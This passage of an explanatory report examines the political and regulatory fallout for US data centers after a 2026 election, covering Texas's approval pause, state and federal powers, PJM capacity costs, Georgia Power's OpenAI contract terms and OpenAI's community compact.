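Three days after Abbott ordered the pause, Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that the research company BNEF had warned the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion. KERA News reported in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) that about 300 large data centers could face delays. These figures describe potential delays. BNEF's 49.8 GW is more than seven times the 6.6 GW that was otherwise ready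 to switch on, and BNEF made its estimate before ERCOT had set an end date. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that Abbott's letter contained no timetable and was not a moratorium on development. Builders could continue construction, but they couldn't know when their data centers would get power.

ERCOT also tried to limit disruption by asking the utility commission to let projects continue, during the audit, through the quarterly stability studies that a large load must pass before it can connect. The commission agreed on 20 August, according to Pillsbury's *Texas Data Center Interconnections Audit Gate Governor Abbott Directive Update*. This allowed six projects totalling 2 GW to keep their projected dates in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totalling 6.9 GW, to keep theirs in the spring. Some developers weren't ready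 anyway. Only about 18% of the 290 technical models that ERCOT had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

OpenAI wrote to Abbott on 10 August, a week after his order. It said the letter set out its commitment to responsible AI infrastructure in Texas, and that it looked forward to working with state and local leaders, utilities and communities. Inside Climate News reports that as groups of developers promised to comply with the audit, Abbott's office cited their promises as proof that his directive was working. "Guidelines from the governor aren’t laws", Hinojosa objected in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026), and she asked what would happen when companies did not comply.

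### What happened to the pause after the vote

Abbott's September order to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) closed a gap in the August one. A campus with its own gas turbines could do without a grid connection for a while, but it still needed an air permit, and builders needed stormwater permits for construction sites. The order proved hard to carry out. In October, the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some data center construction permits were still going through. TCEQ suspended them, then shut down its entire automated filing system and made developers apply on paper, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune report carried by The Gilmer Mirror.

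The environmental part of the freeze ended on Friday 13 November, ten days after Abbott's defeat. His office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and TCEQ resumed reviewing permits. Abbott's September letter had told TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", but ERCOT's report was still almost four weeks away. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign, objecting that the agency was issuing permits before residents had seen the findings. TCEQ replied that it would judge applications under all relevant state and federal laws. It may well be right about its legal duties, since those laws don't require an ERCOT audit, but then it is hard to explain why it stopped issuing permits in September.

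ERCOT said it would withhold grid approvals from large data centers until it had verified the projects in Batch Zero. It plans to file the verification report and the community study on 10 December, and the utility commission is due to discuss both on 17 December. This timetable did not change when environmental permits resumed.

If the commission is satisfied, finished projects could start connecting shortly before Christmas, about a month before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. Developers have good reason to use that month, because a new governor would find it much harder to stop a data center that is already running than one waiting for approval. By 17 December, the pause would have lasted four and a half months. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that the delay also affects ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and reliability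 assessment, so the wider planning work may take longer to recover.

### What Hinojosa can do from January

In July, Hinojosa argued in her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that Abbott could impose a moratorium immediately by emergency executive order. Texas law gives governors broad powers once they declare a disaster, but a judge might doubt that an industry's growth counts as one, especially after the state spent years trying to attract it. As governor, she could more safely write to the agencies, as Abbott did.

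But Abbott was writing to commissioners he had appointed. Members of the utility commission and TCEQ serve staggered six-year terms, and a Texas governor can't dismiss a predecessor's appointees. Hinojosa will be able to fill seats as they open, with state senate confirmation. Until then she will need the cooperation of officials who have just restarted the permits she wants to stop. Public support for a pause and pressure from the Republican legislators who also want tighter rules may persuade them.

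The agencies have doubts about their own powers. *Texas energy agencies respond to governor's data center directive* (Weber, 2026) reported that ERCOT and the utility commission asked the legislature in July to expand their authority. They still accepted Abbott's pause a few days later. A developer who objected would have had difficulty taking the case to court. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity and that complaints about it belong first with the utility commission, which was also carrying out Abbott's order.

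Hinojosa's main promises need legislation. A governor can't use a letter to abolish a tax exemption, make water contracts unenforceable or give counties a veto. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May, and the Texas constitution bars it from passing most bills in the first 60 days unless the governor declares the subject an emergency. A new law normally takes effect about 90 days after the session ends, unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date. If Hinojosa managed to stop permits on her first day and kept them stopped until the new protections took effect, the pause could last until the end of August.

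Hinojosa's proposed moratorium on data center approvals may end as early as January. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes it as lasting until the legislature meets that month to pass protections, but in a television interview she spoke of keeping it until those laws had passed, which would delay developers several months longer. Hinojosa and Abbott also agree on much of what the laws should contain. Before the election, Abbott's spokesman said the governor wanted to end the sales-tax break and write his standards into law, according to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*. Republican legislators could therefore pass much of this without feeling that they had given in to Hinojosa.

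A long pause would have effects well beyond Texas. Bickerton cites a CNN estimate that the state is due to host a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure. He also cites a Baird Equity Research study that lists Oracle and CoreWeave, both OpenAI suppliers, among the companies that a halt on approvals or construction could hurt. Of OpenAI's own Texas sites, the one in Milam County is the most exposed to a pause.

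### Ohio and Georgia

Amy Acton becomes governor of Ohio on 11 January and will have influence over the Pike County campus through the officials she appoints. Most of the campus's power has to come from new plants and transmission lines. The Ohio Power Siting Board must approve any plant of 50 MW or more and most major lines, and most of its voting members are heads of state departments, whom the governor appoints. Acton will also choose the director of the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency, which issues air permits for gas plants. She can't, however, repeal a zoning approval or order private builders off their land.

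The board has to apply the criteria in state law, and a developer can appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court. Those criteria include the public interest, so the board has some discretion. In 2022, it refused a solar farm in Greene County, largely because local governments opposed it. Opponents of a gas plant for a data center could ask the board to refuse it on the same grounds. SB Energy would probably rather accept Acton's conditions than fight over several gigawatts of power plants.

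Zoning may matter less in that part of Ohio because many rural townships have none. Two of the November measures introduced it in unincorporated parts of Adams County, next to Pike. A statewide moratorium on construction would require the legislature to act, as would ending the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers. If neither happens, the constitutional amendment that campaigners want to put to voters in 2027 is a greater threat to the Pike County campus than anything Acton can do alone, because a constitutional ban would override state officials who supported the campus.

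Georgia's governor has less power over data centers. Voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, the state's utility commission, so Keisha Lance Bottoms can't appoint a majority or tell the members how to vote. The commission had already approved Georgia Power's expansion in December 2025. The state constitution gives zoning power to cities and counties and lets the legislature set procedures. Bottoms will have some influence over the state's environmental regulator when she takes office in the week of 11 January, but the regulator decides only whether each project meets pollution rules.

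Bottoms's shift of emphasis by December from a moratorium to limits on tax breaks therefore makes legal sense. Georgia's legislators can narrow the exemption by an ordinary law. They voted to suspend it in 2024, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill. A governor who wants to sign such a bill would remove that obstacle. Narrowing the exemption would raise OpenAI's costs at the Effingham campus, perhaps considerably if the change applied to chips, but would not take away its power contract or existing zoning. OpenAI might still get the exemption, depending on the grandfather clause.

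### Congress and the federal regulators

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they can't stop data centers on their own. A bill needs either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto, which would require many Republican votes. Trump thinks opposition to data centers helps China, so he is unlikely to sign a national moratorium.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on new AI data centers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill meant to keep the cost of data centers out of household electricity bills. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has a much better chance of passing, because both parties campaigned on power prices. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

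The new majority could also attach conditions to spending or defence bills that the president would find hard to veto. It can hold hearings and demand documents without his agreement. A hearing could make public the contracts and cost estimates that local officials and developers have kept secret, which would help opponents of the next project, but it can't revoke a county's permit.

Federal regulators have been moving in the industry's favour. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, to consider standard terms for connecting users that draw more than 20 MW to the grid. Two months later, FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for 13 states including Ohio, to write clearer rules for data centers placed beside power plants. Standard terms could shorten the wait for a connection, but they also risk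 a legal dispute, because states have traditionally controlled how utilities connect retail customers.

FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas, so federal rules would not have prevented Abbott's pause. FERC also cannot make a county rezone farmland. In July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to make federal land available for data centers, which offers another way around local opposition. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but it is less clear whether zoning binds a private company that leases the land. A data center there still needs power, water and usually state permits.

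### How much has opposition stopped?

There is no official national count of blocked data centers. The tracking project Data Center Watch estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion over about two years. It counted a further $98 billion blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. The news site Heatmap found that at least 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. Together, they would have needed 4.7 GW of electricity.

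These counts rely heavily on news reports and public records. The dollar totals have serious weaknesses because they use the value the developer announced, which may or may not include chips, and combine projects delayed by a few months with cancelled ones. A developer may blame neighbours for a cancellation when it also lacked money or a customer, and some cancelled projects are proposed again in a nearby county. On the other hand, trackers can't count projects that companies never proposed because they expected to lose, and there may be more of these after November.

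Heatmap's figure is easier to interpret because it covers only cancellations and measures them in power. The five OpenAI campuses under construction at the time of the vote total 8.1 GW, more than all the capacity Heatmap recorded as cancelled nationwide in 2025. This comparison makes the industry look somewhat stronger than it is, because large sites take years to build and the cancellations cover only one year. Still, it suggests that opposition had redirected or removed a modest part of the expansion before the election.

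The clearest loss since the election is the 300 MW project in Hubbard. The Texas pause held up far more capacity, but it began three months before the election, and most of the projects that were ready should be connected when it ends. Goldman Sachs warned that moratoriums could affect 45% of planned growth. That warning is about what governors might do, and the new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia can't act before January. A count of stopped or delayed projects made now would therefore miss most of the election's effect.

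### What other builders did after the vote

Google announced a $17 billion investment in Wyoming two days after the election. The data center will be its first in the state, and Reuters treated the announcement as a sign that large technology companies remain committed to building. The timing doesn't prove much about the vote, because a company can't choose a site, negotiate for power and plan an investment that large in two days. But Google could have postponed the announcement, and it went ahead on a day when investors were selling AI shares.

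Wyoming is the least populous state and was not among the ten that voted on data center measures. If companies respond to the election by moving to such places, national construction could stay high while Ohio and Georgia lose projects. It is hard to say how much capacity Google is adding for its $17 billion. That amount would pay for about 0.3 GW at Friar's cost per gigawatt, which includes chips, or 2.7 GW at the price OpenAI has announced for Effingham County, which seems to exclude most of the equipment.

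Reuters also cited a Bloomberg report that ByteDance, TikTok's creator, was considering an expansion of its data center project in northeastern Brazil. This is weak evidence about the effect of the American vote, because ByteDance had not decided and, as a Chinese company, has its own reasons to build outside the United States. OpenAI's deal with TensorWave on 16 November is more relevant, though TensorWave will still need buildings with permits and power.

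## Who pays for the electricity

A large data center can raise other people's electricity bills even if it pays its own in full, but it can also lower them if it helps pay for plants and power lines that the utility would need anyway. Many voters who opposed data centers in November were concerned about their bills. The evidence for that concern varies by location and is strongest in PJM, the multi-state grid that includes Ohio. In Georgia, OpenAI's contract protects households fairly well, although some of that protection depends on the utility signing up still more data centers.

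### How a campus reaches a household bill

Data centers affect other customers' bills most directly through the wholesale markets where many utilities buy power. Each hour, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the energy price for everyone buying at the market rate. If a large new user causes a more expensive plant to run, those buyers all pay more. PJM also runs a capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It normally buys capacity three years ahead based on a demand forecast, so a data center can raise bills before it is built.

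The costs of shared plants and lines reach customers' bills more slowly. A utility usually recovers these costs, plus a profit, from all its customers, using a formula approved by the state's utility commission. Georgia's formula is based on how much electricity each group of customers uses at the 12 monthly peaks. In an August letter to the commission, the environmental group NRDC (2026) and two allies warned that the formula could charge households for about half the cost of plants needed for OpenAI. In PJM, the dispute is over power lines. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a federal order on large users had left open who pays for network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

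Bills can also rise if the data center is never built or closes early. The utility still has to pay for what it built to serve the data center, and other customers may have to cover the unpaid part, called a stranded cost.

A data center lowers other customers' bills when it pays the utility more than it adds to the utility's costs. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so it charges one cent per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A new campus then buys another 20 TWh. If existing plants and lines can serve it, the charge falls to 0.83 cents. If the utility has to add $200 million a year in fixed costs, the charge stays at one cent. Above that amount, the charge rises for everyone.

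### Why paying the full cost may not be enough

Let T₀ be what all customers together would pay without the campus, and T₁ what they pay with it. The added cost is C = T₁ − T₀. If the campus pays P, everyone else pays T₁ − P. As a group, they are no worse off if:

T₁ − P ≤ T₀, or P ≥ C

C includes any increase in the price of power that other customers would have bought anyway. Suppose they buy 100 units at $10 each, for $1,000 in total. The campus needs 10 units, and the extra demand raises the price to $12. The campus and the other customers now pay $1,320 in total, so C is $320. The campus pays the full market price of its power, $120, but the others pay $1,200 for the same 100 units, $200 more than before.

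For the Effingham County campus, OpenAI promises to pay the full infrastructure and electric-service costs "required to serve it". That clearly covers a substation on the site, and presumably a share of new power plants. It's less clear that it covers higher market prices for other customers, or a new power line that the utility can also justify on other grounds. OpenAI separately promises that residents' rates won't go up because of the project, which is much closer to P ≥ C. That promise is hard to check, because nobody can observe what Georgians' bills would have been without the campus. The distinction between the two promises also matters for the power pledge in OpenAI's November commitments.

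Households can also lose when P exceeds C for customers as a whole, if the formula for dividing costs gives the benefit to factories and offices.

### If the campus leaves after five years

Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on plants and lines for one campus and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years, at $66.7 million a year. The campus pays that amount for five years and then leaves. Ignoring returns and interest, $1.67 billion remains, or about $667 for each of the utility's 2.5 million other customers. Paying it off over the remaining 25 years would cost each of them about $27 a year.

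A contract can shift much of this back to the campus. Under a minimum payment, the campus pays for a set share of its reserved capacity, such as 80%, even in months when it uses less. An exit fee makes it pay those minimums for the rest of the contract if it leaves. Financial assurance, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, gives the utility something to collect if the campus can't pay.

| Terms of the contract | Utility collects after the exit | Left for other customers | Per customer |
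|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | $1.67 billion | $667 |
| 15 years, 80% minimum | $533 million | $1.13 billion | $453 |
| 25 years, 80% minimum | $1.07 billion | $600 million | $240 |
| 25 years, 100% minimum | $1.33 billion | $333 million | $133 |
| As above, but the customer is bankrupt and posted collateral for half its exit fee | $667 million | $1.0 billion | $400 |

Even a campus that pays 100% under its contract leaves part of the power plant's cost unpaid if the contract is shorter than the plant's life. NRDC and its allies therefore want contracts of at least 20 years, and note that at least six large-load tariffs (special terms for very big customers) already require 15 or more.

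The last row is the relevant one for OpenAI because the company loses so much money. An exit fee is worth only what the customer can pay when it leaves. NRDC prefers cash and letters of credit to a parent company's guarantee, since data center owners can use complicated financing to limit what they owe. It cites a project in Louisiana, where Meta sold 80% of its stake on the day the state approved three gas plants for the site. The deal would let Meta leave after as little as four years.

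The example leaves out interest and profit, which are large. Georgia Power's expansion will cost $16.3 billion to build, but the commission's staff expected customers to pay $50 billion to $60 billion for it over the coming decades, according to Fortune (2025). On the other hand, a utility with an unused power plant would normally look for another buyer, and would probably find one if only OpenAI left. If demand for AI fell generally, several campuses might leave at once, and there would be few buyers for their power.

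### What data centers have cost in PJM

The price of capacity in PJM rose ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high. The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The data center demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks whether PJM's markets are working properly.

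| Year of supply, from June | Price per MW per day | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | Not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

A price cap that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, won in a settlement with PJM held down prices in the last three capacity auctions. Without it, the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72 per megawatt-day, according to Techstrong.it. Even at $325, PJM secured only 152,083 MW of the 156,013 MW it required, according to Power Magazine.

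Monitoring Analytics measures the effect of data centers by comparing what the auctions cost with what they would have cost if the forecast had contained no data centers. It attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion to them, and $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46% of the total. Its percentages can look inconsistent because it uses two different bases. In its annual report, Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculates that data centers added $6.5 billion to the 2027/28 auction, which is 40% of the actual cost but a 65.5% increase over the cost without them.

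About $6.2 billion of that $6.5 billion was for data centers that developers had not yet built, the trade publication Utility Dive reports. Data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in that year's forecast peak (PJM, 2025). Such forecasts can change quickly. After the 2027/28 auction fell short, PJM planned to buy another 6,800 MW in a special purchase, but utilities have since lowered their forecasts of large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. PJM's customers could therefore end up paying for capacity to serve data centers that never open.

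Households pay only part of these billions. Data centers pay capacity charges too, and some utilities own their plants or have bought power under long contracts, which shields them from the auction price. PJM (2026) notes that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are themselves only part of a retail bill.

According to the monitor, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, counting energy, capacity, transmission and smaller charges, and would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions. For a household using the national average of 863 kilowatt-hours a month, the difference comes to about $9.60 a month if the utility passes all of it on. A household that heats with electricity would pay considerably more.

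That is a real burden, but it's not the main reason wholesale power became so expensive this year. The cost rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour from the first half of 2025, and data centers' effect on capacity prices explains at most 29% of this, or about $11. Energy prices account for 61%. They were $155 per megawatt-hour in January but had fallen to between $40 and $48 by the spring, so winter weather and fuel probably mattered more than data centers. Data centers may still have caused some of the increase in energy prices. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that they had also raised energy and transmission costs, neither of which is included in the $11.

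The research firm SemiAnalysis blames PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in the model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They also consider the auction badly designed. SemiAnalysis sells data on power and data centers, but this doesn't make its calculation wrong. Its estimate doesn't really contradict the monitor's. Monitoring Analytics estimates what customers would have saved without the data centers under PJM's existing rules, whereas *Full of Cold Air* estimates what they would have saved if the rules had been corrected and the data centers had stayed. The two estimates can include many of the same dollars if a flawed auction makes prices rise more than necessary when demand grows.

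High prices should eventually attract new power plants. The State of New Jersey argues that they haven't attracted enough so far, partly because investors don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules. Opposition to data centers adds to that uncertainty. The November vote could therefore lower the demand forecast but also make investors more reluctant to build plants, and it is hard to say which would affect prices more.

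### Why other places look different

National evidence for the years before 2025 is more favorable to data centers. In a 2025 study, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared retail electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024. After inflation, prices tended to fall in states where demand grew faster, which is consistent with utilities spreading fixed costs over more sales. The study covers demand growth from all sources, including factories and new homes. Low prices may also have caused some of the growth, because companies that use a lot of power prefer to build where it is cheap.

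Much of the conflict with the PJM figures comes from the difference in dates. The study's data end in 2024, and PJM's $269.92 capacity price took effect in June 2025. Until then, many utilities had spare plants and lines that a new customer could help pay for. Once that spare capacity is used up, the next data center needs new equipment at today's prices. A data center that opened in 2020 may have lowered its neighbours' bills even if an identical one opening in 2028 raises them.

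Who pays also depends on how a state organises its electricity. Georgia Power owns plants and sells directly to households at rates the commission sets, so Georgians don't face anything like PJM's capacity auction. They are more exposed to stranded costs, because the utility builds plants expecting its customers to pay for them. Texas has no capacity market, and a shortage there raises energy prices. OpenAI's New Mexico campus is to generate its own electricity, which should keep most of the cost off local power bills unless it later needs the grid as a backup.

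Electricity bills also lag behind a utility's costs. Georgia Power's base rates are frozen until the end of 2028, so they would not rise yet even if data centers were already driving up the utility's costs. The freeze is therefore not evidence that data centers are harmless.

### What Georgia obtained for its households

Georgia has had special rules since 2025 for new customers that need 100 MW or more. Each customer pays the ordinary rate or a minimum bill, whichever is higher, and a customer that leaves early owes the minimum bills for the rest of its contract. The Georgia Public Service Commission adopted these rules in its *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025), though its staff had only an outline of how Georgia Power would set the minimum and could not reproduce the calculation.

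OpenAI's contract was the first to cause serious trouble under these rules. In August, the staff's director of utilities, Tom Bond, told commissioners he would object unless Georgia Power agreed to changes (Kann, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*). The utility gave the staff more time, and the two sides reached an agreement on 26 August, about an hour before the new deadline. The elected commissioners did not have to vote, because a contract counts as approved if the staff raise no objection within 30 days. NRDC had asked for a vote on any contract above a certain size and suggested 500 MW as a possible threshold, which is less than a sixth of the size of OpenAI's contract.

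Georgia Power made two important concessions. If a data center ends its contract early, the utility won't try to recover the shortfall from customers below 100 MW, including every household. It also promised at least $15 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical residential bill from 2029 to 2031, up from an earlier $8.50. Kann and Swartz (2026) explain in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that this means base rates will be $15 lower than they would otherwise have been. According to The Current GA's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power’s massive contract with OpenAI* (2026), storm damage or fuel costs could easily add more than that, so bills won't necessarily fall by $15.

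It seems plausible that Georgia Power's large-load contracts could fund savings of $180 a year for 2.5 million households. Those savings would total $450 million a year, and the company expects the contracts to bring in an extra $950 million a year, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*.

The exact wording, in a joint statement that the staff and the utility filed with the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), leaves some gaps:

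- The protection against shortfalls lasts only for the initial term of each contract. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power runs for 25 years, and many plants and lines last 30 or more.
- It compares revenue with the *forecast* cost of serving data centers. If a plant goes over budget, the overrun isn't part of that calculation, and regulators would have to deal with it in a later rate case.
- Georgia Power owes the full $15 only if it signs enough large-load contracts to use the new capacity that the commission approved in December 2025, nearly 10 GW.
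- If a change in the law seriously harms the agreement, the staff and the utility must discuss whether to modify it.

The last two could matter after the election. If Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms persuades legislators to cut tax breaks for data centers, some developers may go elsewhere, and Georgia Power would have fewer contracts to pay for the $15. Until at least 2031, voters may have to choose between lower bills and fewer data centers. Georgia Power would also have more plants than it needs. The Georgia Public Service Commission acknowledged that its staff raised this concern before the December approval, and the utility agreed to backstop the expected demand financially.

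Consumer groups gave the deal a cautious welcome. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch told Kann and Swartz that the letter was "full of ‘ifs’" that could still let costs reach other customers. Georgia Conservation Voters thought it might be the most advanced regulation of its kind in the country if a majority of commissioners enforces it in the 2028 rate case. Both reactions seem fair, because the agreement is considerably stronger than the 2025 rules but outsiders can't calculate how well it would work. Georgia Power's *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026) classifies the entire contract as a trade secret. The utility has promised public summaries of its contracts and a twice-yearly report on its data center customers, which should help.

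### Terms in other states

Other states with OpenAI sites have also moved towards minimum payments and exit fees. Most of the terms below come from NRDC's letter, which covers both approved and proposed tariffs.

| Utility | OpenAI site it serves | Minimum payment | Further protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | Effingham County | Minimum bill, set for each contract | Minimum bills owed for the rest of the term |
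| AEP Ohio | Pike County | 85% of contracted demand | No reduction in contracted capacity |
| Wisconsin Electric (as proposed) | Port Washington | 100% of firm demand | Exit fee equal to the unpaid value of dedicated facilities |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan | None | 80% of contracted demand | Collateral for half the remaining minimum charges |

NRDC lists AEP Ohio's minimum at 90%, which was the utility's original proposal. In July 2025, Ohio's commission approved a minimum of 85% for up to 12 years, including four years for the customer to build up its demand. Consumers Energy's terms show what Michigan's regulators consider reasonable, but they don't apply to OpenAI's Michigan campus, which is in the territory of another utility, DTE, and has its own special contracts.

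Ohio's tariff protects households less than its percentage suggests. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so the 85% applies to the cost of lines and doesn't affect PJM's capacity price. An 8 GW computing campus could meet every term of the tariff and still make power more expensive from New Jersey to Illinois. Households would be best protected if SB Energy and its partners added as much reliable generating capacity as the Pike County campus uses. They will need new plants for most of the site anyway, but if the campus starts up before those plants do, it will have to take capacity from other customers.

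Collateral varies even more than minimum payments. Virginia requires $1.5 million per megawatt from Dominion's large customers and releases a fourteenth of it each year. Customers with good credit can get a discount of up to 70%. At the full Virginia rate, the 3,210 MW in OpenAI's Georgia contract would require $4.8 billion, or $1.4 billion with the maximum discount. OpenAI has enough cash for either, but it might struggle to get the discount because the major agencies haven't rated it. Texas asks for $50,000 per megawatt in its audit, one-thirtieth of Virginia's figure, which would cover little of the cost of an abandoned power plant.

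### Cutting the campus's power at peak times

Utilities build enough plants to meet the highest demand of the year, even if it lasts only a few hours. A customer that uses less power in those hours therefore costs less to serve. Under a flexible connection, the customer agrees to use less then in return for getting power sooner or on better terms.

Under the 25-year agreement, Georgia Power can cut its supply to the Effingham County campus by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high, almost a third of the roughly 3,200 MW the campus is expected to need. If the cuts come at the right times, the utility has to plan for only about 2,200 MW at the peak, and it expects to build fewer plants for future growth as a result. Construction in its current expansion costs an average of about $1.6 million per megawatt, so avoiding 1,000 MW of new capacity might save about $1.6 billion. Households would also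 have less to lose if OpenAI left, because the utility would have built less capacity to serve the campus.

OpenAI should lose little electricity to the cuts. If Georgia Power used the full 1,000 MW for 100 hours a year, the campus would lose 100,000 megawatt-hours, less than 0.5% of its annual use at 80% load. But the computing is worth far more than the power. At Friar's figure of about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, those 100 hours are worth $114 million in revenue, while 1,000 MW of capacity costs about $119 million a year at PJM's latest price. OpenAI would lose much less revenue if it could pause training and catch up later, or send customers' requests to another site. It could also use batteries or diesel generators, though the generators would create noise and fumes for the neighbours.

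The value of the agreement depends on details missing from Georgia Power's announcement, such as how much warning OpenAI gets and how long a cut can last. A campus that can reduce its load for four hours is useful on a hot afternoon but much less useful in a three-day cold spell.

Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand during grid emergencies. This protects other customers' supply, but because emergencies are rare, it does less to reduce the number of power plants and lines they pay for.

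PJM has proposed going further. From June 2027, when power is scarce, it would cut off new users of 50 MW or more that had not secured their own capacity, before taking other pre-emergency measures. PJM would not need to buy capacity for these users, so it would exclude them from the demand that sets the auction price. Chilsen (2026) welcomed this in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, writing for the Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group that had fought for it. Data centers could still claim compensation for the cuts, and states would decide who pays. In August the plan was awaiting approval from FERC, the federal energy regulator. It would probably cover the first 800 MW at Pike County, due in 2028.

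The plan has not yet settled the dispute over PJM's next capacity auction, due this month. Howland (2026) reported on 19 November, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, that state consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from its forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. If PJM keeps to its timetable and forecast, Ohio households will be committed to paying for another year of capacity for data centers, even if their own towns have just voted to keep those data centers out.

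## What OpenAI promised host communities, and who can enforce it

OpenAI's National Community Compact of 5 November 2026 is much more specific than the company's January pledge but covers far fewer sites. It applies to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, while partners own most of the capacity OpenAI plans to use. Residents could do little in court with the compact alone. It will protect them mainly where its terms also appear in contracts, permits or electricity tariffs.

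Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reproduces the main commitments from OpenAI's announcement. Each campus is to have its own compact, which will reflect local priorities and include a set of promises common to all campuses. OpenAI's January pledge, *Stargate Community*, also offered each site its own plan, but with fewer commitments.

| Subject | January 2026 | November 2026 |
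|---|---|---|
| Sites | Every Stargate site | Future campuses OpenAI owns and operates |
| Power | Pay its own way so that local prices don't rise | Pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure needed to serve it; financial assurance before major spending |
| Water | Prioritise closed-loop or low-water cooling | The same, plus a water plan for each campus and published water use |
| Plans and noise | Nothing specific | Construction plans and independent noise studies before operations begin and annually afterward |
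| Secrecy | Nothing | No non-disclosure agreements with public officials, with exceptions |
| Jobs | Training academies and work with unions | Published job forecasts, with yearly figures on hiring and apprenticeships |
| Local investment | Projects developed with local partners | Sustained investment in priorities that residents help select |
| Reporting | Nothing | A public report each year and a permanent local contact |

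OpenAI may have promised households less on electricity prices in November than it did in January. In January, it said it would pay its way "so that our operations don't increase your electricity prices". In November, it promised to pay for its own electricity and the infrastructure that serves it. The November promise is easier to check, but it doesn't cover any rise in the market price that everyone else pays.

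Financial assurance is a valuable addition, but OpenAI's announcement does not give an amount. Its wording would allow either the low rate that Texas used in its audit or Virginia's rate, which is thirty times higher.

On water and noise, OpenAI mostly promised to provide information. "Prioritising" closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water, doesn't limit how much water a campus may use. Neighbours will be able to compare each site's published water use with the forecast, but the figures may leave out water used to generate the campus's electricity. A noise study doesn't oblige anyone to make a loud building quieter unless a local rule sets a limit, like the one voters in Perry, Ohio, approved.

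OpenAI's promise to publish construction plans is also unclear about timing. It could mean publishing them only before a campus starts operating, when the buildings are already up. CBINEWS, a Chinese technology trade site, interprets it in *OpenAI给数据中心立规矩* (2026) as a promise to publish before construction. That reading fits better with OpenAI's promise to consult residents early enough to shape the project. A local compact could settle the question by setting a publication date.

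### The end of most secrecy agreements

Of OpenAI's promises, the one on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) departs most clearly from what the company did before. *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026), an Atlanta Journal-Constitution investigation, reports that OpenAI insisted that Effingham County officials sign NDAs while it compared several possible locations. More than 100 people protested outside the company's open house on 23 July, the day after it announced the project.

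OpenAI says in its announcement that it "will not use" NDAs with public officials. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) describes a narrower promise in the compact, that OpenAI will not *require* officials to sign an NDA as a condition of talks. Officials could still sign voluntarily under that version, and those who hope to win a $20 billion project may not feel free to refuse.

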